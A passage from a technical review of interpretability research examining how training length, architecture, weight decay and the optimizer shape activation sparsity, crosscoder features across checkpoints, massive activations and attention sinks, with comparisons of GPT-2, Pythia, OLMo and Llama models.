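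The activation ratio took much longer to settle than the loss did. Luo and colleagues suggest that neurons keep specialising after the loss has almost stopped falling. Two models with the same architecture and equal loss can therefore have different activation ratios. In ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters, the limit of the activation ratio rose with the width-to-depth ratio (width divided by number of layers) until the latter reached about 114, then stayed near 8%. The width-to-depth ratio is 64 in GPT-2 small and 128 in Llama 3 8B.

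### GPT-2's activation function

GPT-2 uses neither ReLU nor SiLU but GELU. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat all three as versions of one function,

$$f(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives SiLU, $\beta = 1.7$ closely approximates GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on 100 billion tokens with each of these three functions and with $\beta = 8$. The models performed about equally well, and activations became sparser as $\beta$ increased. At a given training length, a GELU model should therefore have an activation ratio between those of a SiLU and a ReLU model.

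This doesn't show whether the ratio rises or falls as a GELU model trains for longer. If the trend changes smoothly from rising at $\beta = 1$ to falling at very large $\beta$, it must reverse at some value in between. Neither study locates that value, so GELU could be on either side of it. GPT-2's MLP also has no gate, so only one factor can make a neuron's contribution small, while in Luo's models either of two factors can.

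Researchers could find the direction of the trend by applying Luo's measure to the checkpoints of Pythia and Stanford's replicas of GPT-2, which use GELU without a gate. The falling learning rate would remain a confound.

The SiLU curves are more relevant to Llama 3, which has a gated SiLU MLP. In the 1.2B model, all training beyond 100 billion tokens would add only 0.6 points to the activation ratio. Larger models approached their limits more slowly, so the figure for Llama 3 8B may be higher. Still, these results give little reason to expect that training on trillions of tokens greatly changed the share of active neurons in Llama 3.

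### One dictionary for several checkpoints

The share of active neurons can stay similar while what the model represents changes. A researcher could train a separate SAE on each checkpoint to follow individual features through training, but matching features across SAEs is difficult. Their order differs from one SAE to the next, and even two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn partly different features.

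A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and collects the activation vectors $x_c$ for each token. The crosscoder then computes

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c},$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU or a variant of it. There is a single list of feature activations $f$, but each checkpoint has its own decoder. Feature 500 is thus the same feature throughout, while its direction and strength can change from checkpoint to checkpoint.

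Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\rVert,$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. If the feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its vector there to almost nothing. The length of that vector, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

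Ge, Shu and colleagues checked this interpretation in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether the feature was active. The classifier's error correlated with the decoder norm at −0.87 on average, so features with longer decoder vectors were easier to detect in the checkpoint's own activations.

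In the simple version, a feature is active on the same tokens at every checkpoint, because the checkpoints share $f$. This version can therefore show a feature getting stronger, but not a change in its density. Ge and colleagues added a threshold that depends on the decoder norm, so a feature can be active at one checkpoint and inactive at another on the same token.

### Features that appear during training

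Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, using 32 checkpoints from the untrained network to the end of training. Their largest dictionary for the smaller model had 98,304 features. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random initial weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others started to form around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and peaked at various later times. Before step 1,000, the model had mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur, much as Michaelov and colleagues found.

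Most of the later features lasted, appearing in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints came from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in 66% of all checkpoints.

In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token arose between about 1,000 and 5,000 steps, or 2 to 10 billion tokens. Induction features, which detect that a sequence is repeating and help predict its continuation, appeared mostly between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, or about 20 to 200 billion tokens. The number of passes GPT-2 made over WebText during training is unknown. If Pythia's timing carried over, GPT-2 would have the preceding-token features after a single pass but might lack many of the induction features.

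More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak. Ge and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

The features that mattered for a task also changed during training. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", the model has to connect the verb to "teachers" across the intervening phrase. In Pythia 160M, features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the intervening phrase or its end. Three of these phrase features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. A researcher who identified the most important feature at one checkpoint could be wrong about another checkpoint of the same model.

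Ge and colleagues also came close to measuring superposition during training. They computed the dimensionality of each crosscoder feature with a version of Elhage's formula and summed the results. For Pythia 160M, the total fell and then rose around step 1,000, ending at about 70% of the model's 768 dimensions. The total is hard to interpret as an amount of superposition. With $F$ random directions in $m$ dimensions, the expected total is about $F/(F+m)$ of the dimensions, or 99% here, even though all the directions overlap. The total mainly measures how evenly the directions are spread, and it also depends on dictionary size.

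### From word fragments to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared fewer checkpoints but looked more closely at what each feature does. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. They chose these checkpoints using a test of subject-verb agreement. Accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level.

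To find the features behind this ability, Bayazit and colleagues estimated what would happen if they set each feature to zero. The feature's effect at checkpoint $c$, written $E_c$, is the resulting change in

$$\log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{correct verb}).$$

They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all three:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_{c'}|}$$

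The table shows these shares for five features, along with the description the researchers gave each feature after reading the text that activated it most.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
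| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As training progressed, the model relied less on features for particular words and fragments and more on features for grammatical categories. Many features mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens or mainly at 286 billion, although accuracy at the two checkpoints was similar. So a finding about which features GPT-2 uses for a task could fail on a longer-trained copy of GPT-2 that performs the task equally well.

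The trend also appeared in OLMo 1B, which uses SwiGLU where Pythia uses GELU. Its accuracy mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but new features for abstract categories, such as plural nouns for jobs, kept emerging up to 3 trillion tokens. This is some of the best evidence that training length can change a model's features over the range that separates GPT-2 from modern models. However, Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that describing features is partly subjective, and they described only those with the largest effects on agreement. In Pythia, the learning rate had fallen nearly to its minimum by 286 billion tokens, so learning-rate decay may have caused some of the change.

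The crosscoders can't be used to tell whether the number of features grew, because Bayazit and colleagues fixed the dictionary at 16,384 features in every run and at most 425 went unused in any run. L0, the average number of active features, shows no consistent trend. The table gives L0 in crosscoders for pairs of checkpoints, including pairs from a 1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model.

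| Model | Earliest pair | Middle pair | Latest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 88 | 214 | 190 |
| OLMo 1B | 184 | 227 | 182 |
| BLOOM 1B | 211 | 112 | 96 |

Features appear to become sparser with training in BLOOM but not in Pythia, but this difference may come from the crosscoders rather than the models. All these crosscoders have the same penalty strength $\lambda$, and the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations. If activations grow during training, reconstruction errors grow with the square of that scale, while the penalty grows only in proportion to it. The crosscoder can then lower its total loss by using more active features, even if the model's own features are as sparse as before.

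### When the fit creates the pattern

Crosscoders can easily mislead, as a study of Pythia's output matrix shows. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted crosscoders to the rows of this matrix, which turns the model's final vector into token scores. For Pythia 1B, they used 32 checkpoints, starting with the untrained network. In the resulting dictionary, 24.1% of features were early-decaying, meaning strong near the start of training and much weaker by the end.

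They then fitted another crosscoder to 32 checkpoints of the same training run, starting at step 256. Only 0.02% of its features were early-decaying, even though the matrices at the later checkpoints were the same as before.

He and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose simply because a dictionary starting at step 256 misses the period when these features were strong. They classified the original dictionary's features using only the checkpoints from step 256 onwards, and the early-decaying share was still 25.4%. The pattern therefore depended on including the earliest checkpoints in the fit, where they influence which features the crosscoder learns.

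Unlike Pythia 1B, OLMo 2 7B had few early-decaying features, but its checkpoints in the study started at step 150, after the period that had produced the pattern in Pythia. The two models also differ in architecture, so the result could have been mistaken for an architectural effect. He and colleagues concluded that the choice of checkpoints could explain why OLMo had so few of these features, though they didn't rule out other differences between the models.

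Dictionary size and penalty strength also changed the shares of early-decaying and other features. The timing of the main change was more consistent. In 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries, the output matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (1 to 3.4 billion tokens).

The same caution applies to Ge and colleagues' results, even though their crosscoders used activations instead of weights. Eleven of their 32 checkpoints came from the first 0.4% of training, which probably affected how many features seemed to exist from the start and then fade. The turning point near step 1,000 is better supported because it is close to the one in the output matrix.

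### Comparing GPT-2 and Llama 3 with SAEs

Comparing SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3 is harder still, because the two models can't share a crosscoder as easily as checkpoints of one run can. Their tokenizers split text differently, so their activations don't line up token by token. Researchers usually train a separate SAE on each model, and feature density can then differ solely because of the SAE settings and the models' widths. For example, if both SAEs have 32 features per model dimension and allow 32 active features per token, GPT-2 small's SAE has 24,576 features and Llama 3 8B's has 131,072. The mean density is 0.13% for GPT-2 small, about five times the 0.024% for Llama 3 8B.

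Feature density also depends on the text used to measure it. In any model, a feature for computer code is active more often on a sample with more code. Even if both models process the same text, one word may be two tokens for GPT-2 and one for Llama 3, which changes the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Measuring density per character or per word would reduce this problem. The SAEs may also have been trained on different text, which influences the features they learn.

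The experimenter chooses an SAE's L0, the number of features active at a time, either directly or through the strength of the sparsity penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct L0 and that missing it produces wrong features. In its test on artificial activations made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 blended features that tended to occur together, and this affected every feature in its dictionary. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also blended features, but many remained correct.

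This blending lowers reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true directions had an error of 4.88. If a researcher used the same L0 for GPT-2 and Llama 3, it might suit one model and be too low for the other. That other model's features would then look blended, and a finding could fail to replicate because of the SAE.

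A possible remedy for this criticism is to estimate each model's L0 instead of choosing it. When L0 is right, a typical activation vector should have almost no component along the directions of inactive features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a score from this idea, and in their artificial data it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the best L0 by this score was also the one at which a few SAE features worked best for classifying text. If the method is reliable, a change in estimated L0 across checkpoints would be evidence of a change in the model. One reason for doubt is that the artificial features were all at right angles, whereas features in GPT-2 probably overlap.

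Another criticism is that SAEs find interpretable features even in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other text activated the feature. The descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, but much worse for a control in which random noise replaced the token embeddings.

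A random network is the extreme case of short training. If it and a fully trained model get nearly the same score, similar scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3 are weak evidence that their features are alike. Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the structure comes from the text. If an input is a sum of a few sparse features, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but an SAE can still find the same sparse features $z$.

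Heap and colleagues themselves offer one reply to this criticism. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few, and they became no more complex in later layers. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer. So SAEs do capture an effect of training, but the standard scores don't reflect it. This fits the finding by Bayazit and colleagues that features for particular tokens are more important early in training. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs performed poorly on completely random models.

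A crosscoder that includes the untrained network can separate features that were present from the start from those that formed later, although He's results show that the proportions of the two groups may be unreliable. Researchers can also test what features do. Ge and colleagues removed the features that contributed most to a task, and later kept only those and removed the rest. A few tens of features, out of 98,304, were enough to disrupt or restore Pythia 160M's performance across checkpoints. A random network has no such performance to disrupt, so this test can distinguish it from a trained one, which the scores for feature descriptions could not do.

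## Outlier activations and attention sinks

In most language models, a handful of activation values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, often at the first token of the text. A few of these outliers can dominate an interpretability measurement, such as a comparison of two activation vectors. They appear early in training, but their size and arrangement keep changing long afterwards. Weight decay, architecture and the optimizer also affect them, and some architectures and optimizers prevent them.

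### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation $a$ massive if

$$|a| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad |a| \gtrsim 1{,}000 \times \text{median}(|h|),$$

where $h$ contains every number in the residual stream after one layer, for all tokens and dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four were massive. They always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

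These thresholds fail on small models. In Pythia 14M, a few values are far larger than the rest, but they stay well below 100 and reach only 83 times the median. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the thresholds and tracks the ratio of the largest value to the median. This ratio works at any model size, but it also changes when the median shifts and the largest value stays the same.

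An outlier dimension has large values at many tokens, not just at one or two. Tim Dettmers and colleagues defined it in 2022 as one whose values exceed 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them contained massive activations.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention but carries little content. Sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens, but either can exist without the other.

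### How a large value lets a head do almost nothing

For the token at position $i$, an attention head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ up to that position, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the tokens' values $v_j$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} p_{ij}\,v_j$$

An attention head's weights for each token always sum to 1. Suppose a head copies information from an earlier occurrence of the current word. If the word hasn't occurred before, the head still has to distribute all its attention, and it will copy something irrelevant unless it can attend to a token that adds little to its output.

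Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token comes to play this role in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. This moves its vector towards one particular direction $s$.
2. An early MLP block amplifies that direction. In a few dimensions, its output for an input $\tilde h$ is roughly $c\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$ with a very large $c$. The square keeps the output small for most tokens and makes it huge for a token that lines up with $s$.
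3. The residual stream carries the huge values through the middle layers. A late block then adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them.
4. Before each attention block in between, normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, which the huge values dominate. Everything else in the vector shrinks to almost nothing.
5. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and heads can learn queries that match it.

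Llama 2 7B shows how strong the fourth step is. With values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two of its 4,096 dimensions, the root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}600^2 + 1{,}500^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 47.$$

After division, the two large values are about 55 and 32, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004, so almost no information about the actual word remains. If the first token's score is 5 higher than the score of each of 20 other tokens, it gets $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or 88%, of the attention.

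Sun, Chen and colleagues found that heads copy nearly the same vector from attention-sink tokens to every token in the text. The heads therefore add roughly a constant, like the bias in a linear layer, and pass on little information about the text.

Massive activations at the first token depend more on its position than on its meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. It also found that the jump in activation size happens within a single layer, where the normalisation before the MLP and the MLP itself both contribute.

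Researchers disagree about why training produces this arrangement. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations together keep attention from mixing the tokens' vectors too much. Yihong Chen and co-workers offer an explanation based on gradients. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients accumulate there, and a large root mean square shrinks those gradients when they pass back through the normalisation.

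### GPT-2 has them too

GPT-2's massive activations are about as large as those of Llama 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models that have them only at the first token. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found values of up to 3,000 in a few dimensions of GPT-2's second-to-last layer and showed that these dimensions dominate several standard measures of similarity between activation vectors.

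Removing the massive activations, however, affects GPT-2 and Llama very differently. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, replaced them at the layer where they first appear, using either zero or their average value. The table gives the resulting perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
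| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting massive activations to their average changes nothing in any of these models, which supports the idea that they act as constants. Setting them to zero ruins the Llama models' performance but barely affects GPT-2. A researcher who had tested only GPT-2 might conclude that massive activations don't matter, which would be wrong for Llama 3.

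MLP gating does not reliably predict whether a model tolerates the removal of its massive activations. Most models with ungated MLPs do, but Falcon 7B performs worse despite being ungated, and Phi-4 tolerates the removal even though its MLP is gated. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models depend on their massive activations, and they did not test training length.

Another finding from GPT-2 failed on a Llama model in the same study. Sun, Chen and colleagues had trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, so that heads could direct spare attention there, and massive activations disappeared. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the change shrinks them in GPT-2, but in a Llama model with a billion parameters the largest activation stayed about the same, going from 1,416 to 1,512. The median rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so the ratio of the largest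 activation to the median fell from about 1,800 to about 490. That is below the threshold of 1,000 for massive activations, though Owen and colleagues treat the method as having failed.

Owen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens, about 400 per parameter, and the Llama model on 100 billion, about 100 per parameter. The two models also differ in architecture, size and some of their training data. Any of these differences could have caused the failure.

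The standard GPT-2 that Sun, Chen and colleagues retrained had massive activations after only about 2 billion tokens, a fifth of one pass over WebText. OpenAI's own models were surely trained past this point, however many passes they made. Too little training therefore can't explain any difference between GPT-2 and Llama 3 in whether massive activations exist.

### Growth over Pythia's training run

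Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They averaged the ratio over ten texts at each of at least 37 checkpoints. The untrained networks had no massive activations. The table gives the final ratios for three sizes.

| Model | Largest activation ÷ median | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
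| Pythia 14M | 83 | 21,000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,350 | 210 |
| Pythia 12B | 3,200 | 25 |

The ratio rises with model size even though tokens per parameter fall, so training on many tokens per parameter is not enough to produce a high ratio.

In the first few and last few layers, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within the first 60,000 training steps (about 126 billion tokens), and then declined. In the middle layers, where the ratio was highest, it was still rising slowly at the end of training. This difference between layers was clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

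One formula fits both patterns:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = \tau t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step. The logarithm produces a fast rise that gradually slows, and the exponential eventually pulls the curve back down. $A$ sets the height of the curve, $K$ the level it approaches after very long training, and $\kappa$ the strength of the downward pull. The last two constants convert steps into the curve's own time scale: $\tau$ sets the speed and $t_0$ the starting point. (The paper writes $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for $\kappa$ and $\tau$, but $\lambda$ stands for weight decay here.)

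The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which gives

$$x\ln x = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

The peak is at $x \approx 5.7$ for $\kappa = 0.1$ and at $x \approx 29.5$ for $\kappa = 0.01$, so a pull ten times weaker delays the peak about fivefold. If $\kappa$ is close to zero, training ends before the peak and only the slow rise is visible.

The formula fits well, explaining 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers. But it has five free constants per layer and no theory behind it, so it is a poor guide to longer training. The paper's claim that values in the middle layers would have kept rising with more training also contradicts the formula, in which values in every layer with a positive $\kappa$ eventually fall. Llama 3 was trained for 50 times as long as Pythia, and these data can't show which prediction holds at that length.

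Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that model design governs massive activations, because they could predict some of the constants from architecture alone. The best prediction explained about 85% of the variation between layers for $K$, but only about 6% for $\tau$, which has the most influence on when the peak occurs. The 188 layers come from only nine models, and the researchers acknowledge that width, depth and number of heads mostly grow together in these models. Tokens per parameter also change with model size, so the successful predictions don't show that architecture rather than training length is responsible.

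### Weight decay and the height of the peak

The same group then trained a model with 51 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens to find the cause of the rise and fall (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*). Like GPT-2, the model used learned position vectors, tied embeddings and LayerNorm.

Training continued for 8,000 steps from a checkpoint near the peak, using the same batches with and without weight decay. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, the median activation fell by 11%. When the learning rate also declined on schedule, the median fell by 18%. Without weight decay, the median kept rising. Weight decay therefore caused the decline, and learning-rate decay made it steeper.

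This result is about the typical activation, not the massive one. At a constant learning rate, the largest activation levelled off instead of falling, and it fluctuated more.

The strength of weight decay also affected the largest activation. In runs with $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.4, stronger weight decay made the peak earlier and lower. Its height $m$ followed

$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2},$$

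so four times as much weight decay halved the peak. McClendon and colleagues explain this as a balance. The optimizer pushes the activation up at a rate of about $c/m$, which weakens as $m$ grows, while weight decay pulls it down at a rate of about $\lambda m$. At the peak the two are equal:

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

They chose the form $c/m$ because it reproduces the measured exponent, so the square root isn't an independent prediction. But it also implies that the activation should grow as the square root of training time before weight decay becomes important, and the weights that write to this dimension did grow that way.

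The balance doesn't explain what happens after the peak. In the run with $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined length of those weights kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

Weight decay complicates any comparison between short and long runs. Under the square-root rule that Everett and Qiu found for weight decay, a well-tuned run 100 times longer would have a peak only about a third as high, if the peak's scaling held over that range. Someone comparing the two finished models might attribute the longer run's smaller outliers to the extra tokens instead of the weight decay.

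### Large values that pull away from the rest

McClendon and colleagues also studied how Pythia 410M's largest activations at the sink token relate to one another. They distinguished two measures. Separation is the largest value divided by the median. Isolation is the largest gap in the ranking of the top 15 values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, expressed as a ratio:

$$\text{isolation} = \max_i \frac{s_i}{s_{i+1}}$$

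If the top values are 300, 280, 270 and 16, for example, isolation is $270/16 \approx 17$. An isolation near 1 means the ranking has no clear break.

Separation had largely settled by about step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens. Isolation rose from near 1 to about 17 and was still growing when training ended. The top three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000, by which point most other large dimensions had faded.

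Separation can settle early even though the middle layers rise slowly until the end of training, because most logarithmic growth happens early. A ratio that grew exactly as $\ln t$ would reach 78% of its final value by step 10,000.

When several dimensions share a function, a researcher who removes them one at a time may conclude that they hardly matter. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three dimensions lowered the average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Depending on how long OpenAI trained GPT-2, its training may have ended while several dimensions still shared this function.

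Which dimensions become outliers does not depend on how long training lasts. Three versions of Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds had no top-three outlier dimension in common. In the standard version, the final top three were in place by about step 4,000. A finding about a specific dimension of GPT-2, like one about a single neuron, may therefore fail even on a GPT-2 retrained with a different seed.

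McClendon and colleagues found that separation grew with model size, both in Pythia and in their own models of 51 to 380 million parameters. However, they had trained their own models on only 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and they caution that the comparison "mixes scale with training maturity". Comparisons of Pythia checkpoints similarly mix token count with learning rate.

### Twice the tokens in a 7B model

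Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested training length more directly. They trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then changed one setting at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
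| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| No learning-rate decay | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Half the peak learning rate | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| AdamW's $\beta_2$ at 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |

Doubling the number of training tokens strengthened the sinks but halved the largest activation, so longer training doesn't always make outliers more extreme. The sinks apparently don't depend on ever larger activations, because once normalisation has shrunk the rest of the vector to almost nothing, further growth in the outlier changes little.

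The other rows show that changing other training settings could produce a similar difference. Raising $\beta_2$, which makes AdamW average squared gradients over more steps, shrank the largest activation as much as doubling the number of training tokens did. Leaving out weight decay more than tripled the largest activation.

The model in the table trained without learning-rate decay had a higher sink ratio than the standard model at the same number of tokens, and its largest activation was a quarter smaller. A mid-run checkpoint, whose learning rate has not finished decaying, may therefore differ from a finished run of the same length in both respects.

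This is some of the best available evidence on training length, but each setting has only one reported value, and outliers vary between random seeds. Even the longer run used only about 29 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B.

### Architecture at equal training length

The same study varied the architecture while keeping the training length at 100 billion tokens. The first two changes in the next table make the model more like GPT-2, which has ungated GELU MLPs and attention heads of size 64 instead of 128.

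| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Ungated GELU MLP | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Heads half as large, twice as many | 10.2 | 44.1% | 2,523 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each dimension of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

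Switching to GPT-2's type of MLP raised the sink ratio by 23 points, while doubling the training tokens raised it by 17. Both architecture and training length could therefore explain a difference in sink strength between GPT-2 and Llama 3.

Normalisation has a much larger effect on massive activations. A second normalisation limits what each block can add to the residual stream, which rules out additions in the thousands. Dynamic Tanh squashes every value separately, so one large value can no longer shrink all the others. In both cases most of the sinks remained. Owen and colleagues saw the same with Dynamic Tanh in their Llama model, where the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47 but attention still concentrated on a few tokens. Massive activations are therefore only one of the ways a model can learn to produce a sink.

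A gate on the attention output removes the need for a sink. It multiplies each head's output $y$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector $x$:

$$\tilde y = \text{sigmoid}(W_g x)\odot y$$

If the gate's values are close to zero, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever it attends. This works only if the gate depends on the text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues used gates with fixed values, the sink ratio stayed above 40%.

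In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained models with the architecture of Pythia 410M, with and without a gate. Without the gate, attention to the first token grew sharply in the middle and late layers during training, reaching an average of 8.4% over the whole model. With the gate, it stayed low throughout and ended at 1.3%. The largest activation was 320 without the gate and 67 with it. This looks like an interaction between training and gating, because training strengthened the sinks much more in the model without the gate.

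Massive activations also depend on how layers add to the residual stream. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), a standard transformer developed them after its seventh layer, while models with modified residual connections had none.

OLMo 2 7B shows that architecture can outweigh even very long training. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it, despite its roughly 4 trillion training tokens. It normalises the outputs of its blocks, which should limit large values much as the second normalisation did. The first OLMo 7B, from the same institute, does have massive activations, and setting them to zero raised its perplexity from 7 to over 15,000. The two models also differ in data and training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of architecture less well than the experiments that changed only one thing.

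The choice of which predictions to train on can also strongly affect sinks and outlier activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with the loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards, the sink ratio fell to 13% and the largest activation rose to 38,470. They suggest that sinks mainly help with predictions that depend on nearby words, since heads can attend to a sink instead of distant text.

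### The optimizer

Massive activations occur in single dimensions of the residual stream. Something in training must favour single dimensions, because a transformer's design gives none of them a special status. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would give almost the same network. In the earlier example from Llama 2 7B, a rotation could spread the values of 2,600 and 1,500 over all 4,096 dimensions, at about 47 each, leaving no outlier.

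Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah identified the optimizer as the cause in 2023. As McClendon and colleagues report, they ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision and traced the effect to Adam, on which AdamW is based. Adam computes the update for each weight $i$ as

$$u_i = \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon},$$

where $\hat m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v_i$ a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Because Adam rescales every weight separately, its updates would change if someone rotated the residual stream.

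McClendon and colleagues found support for this in Pythia 410M. They measured how strongly the loss pushes the weights behind the largest activations to grow. The raw push was about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01, so it couldn't have kept the activations large by itself. After Adam's rescaling, it was stronger than weight decay, but for randomly chosen dimensions it stayed near zero.

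Two other studies they cite agree. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues reported in 2023 that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not an inherent result of model size. In 2025, Jungwoo Park and colleagues replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid favouring single dimensions. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and it didn't develop the usual outliers.

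Park's model was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, and on more than three times as many tokens as Pythia, but had no outlier activations. Long training is therefore not sufficient to produce them. The model could still have had attention sinks, because a token's vector can be very long without any single value standing out.

### Which aspects depend on training length

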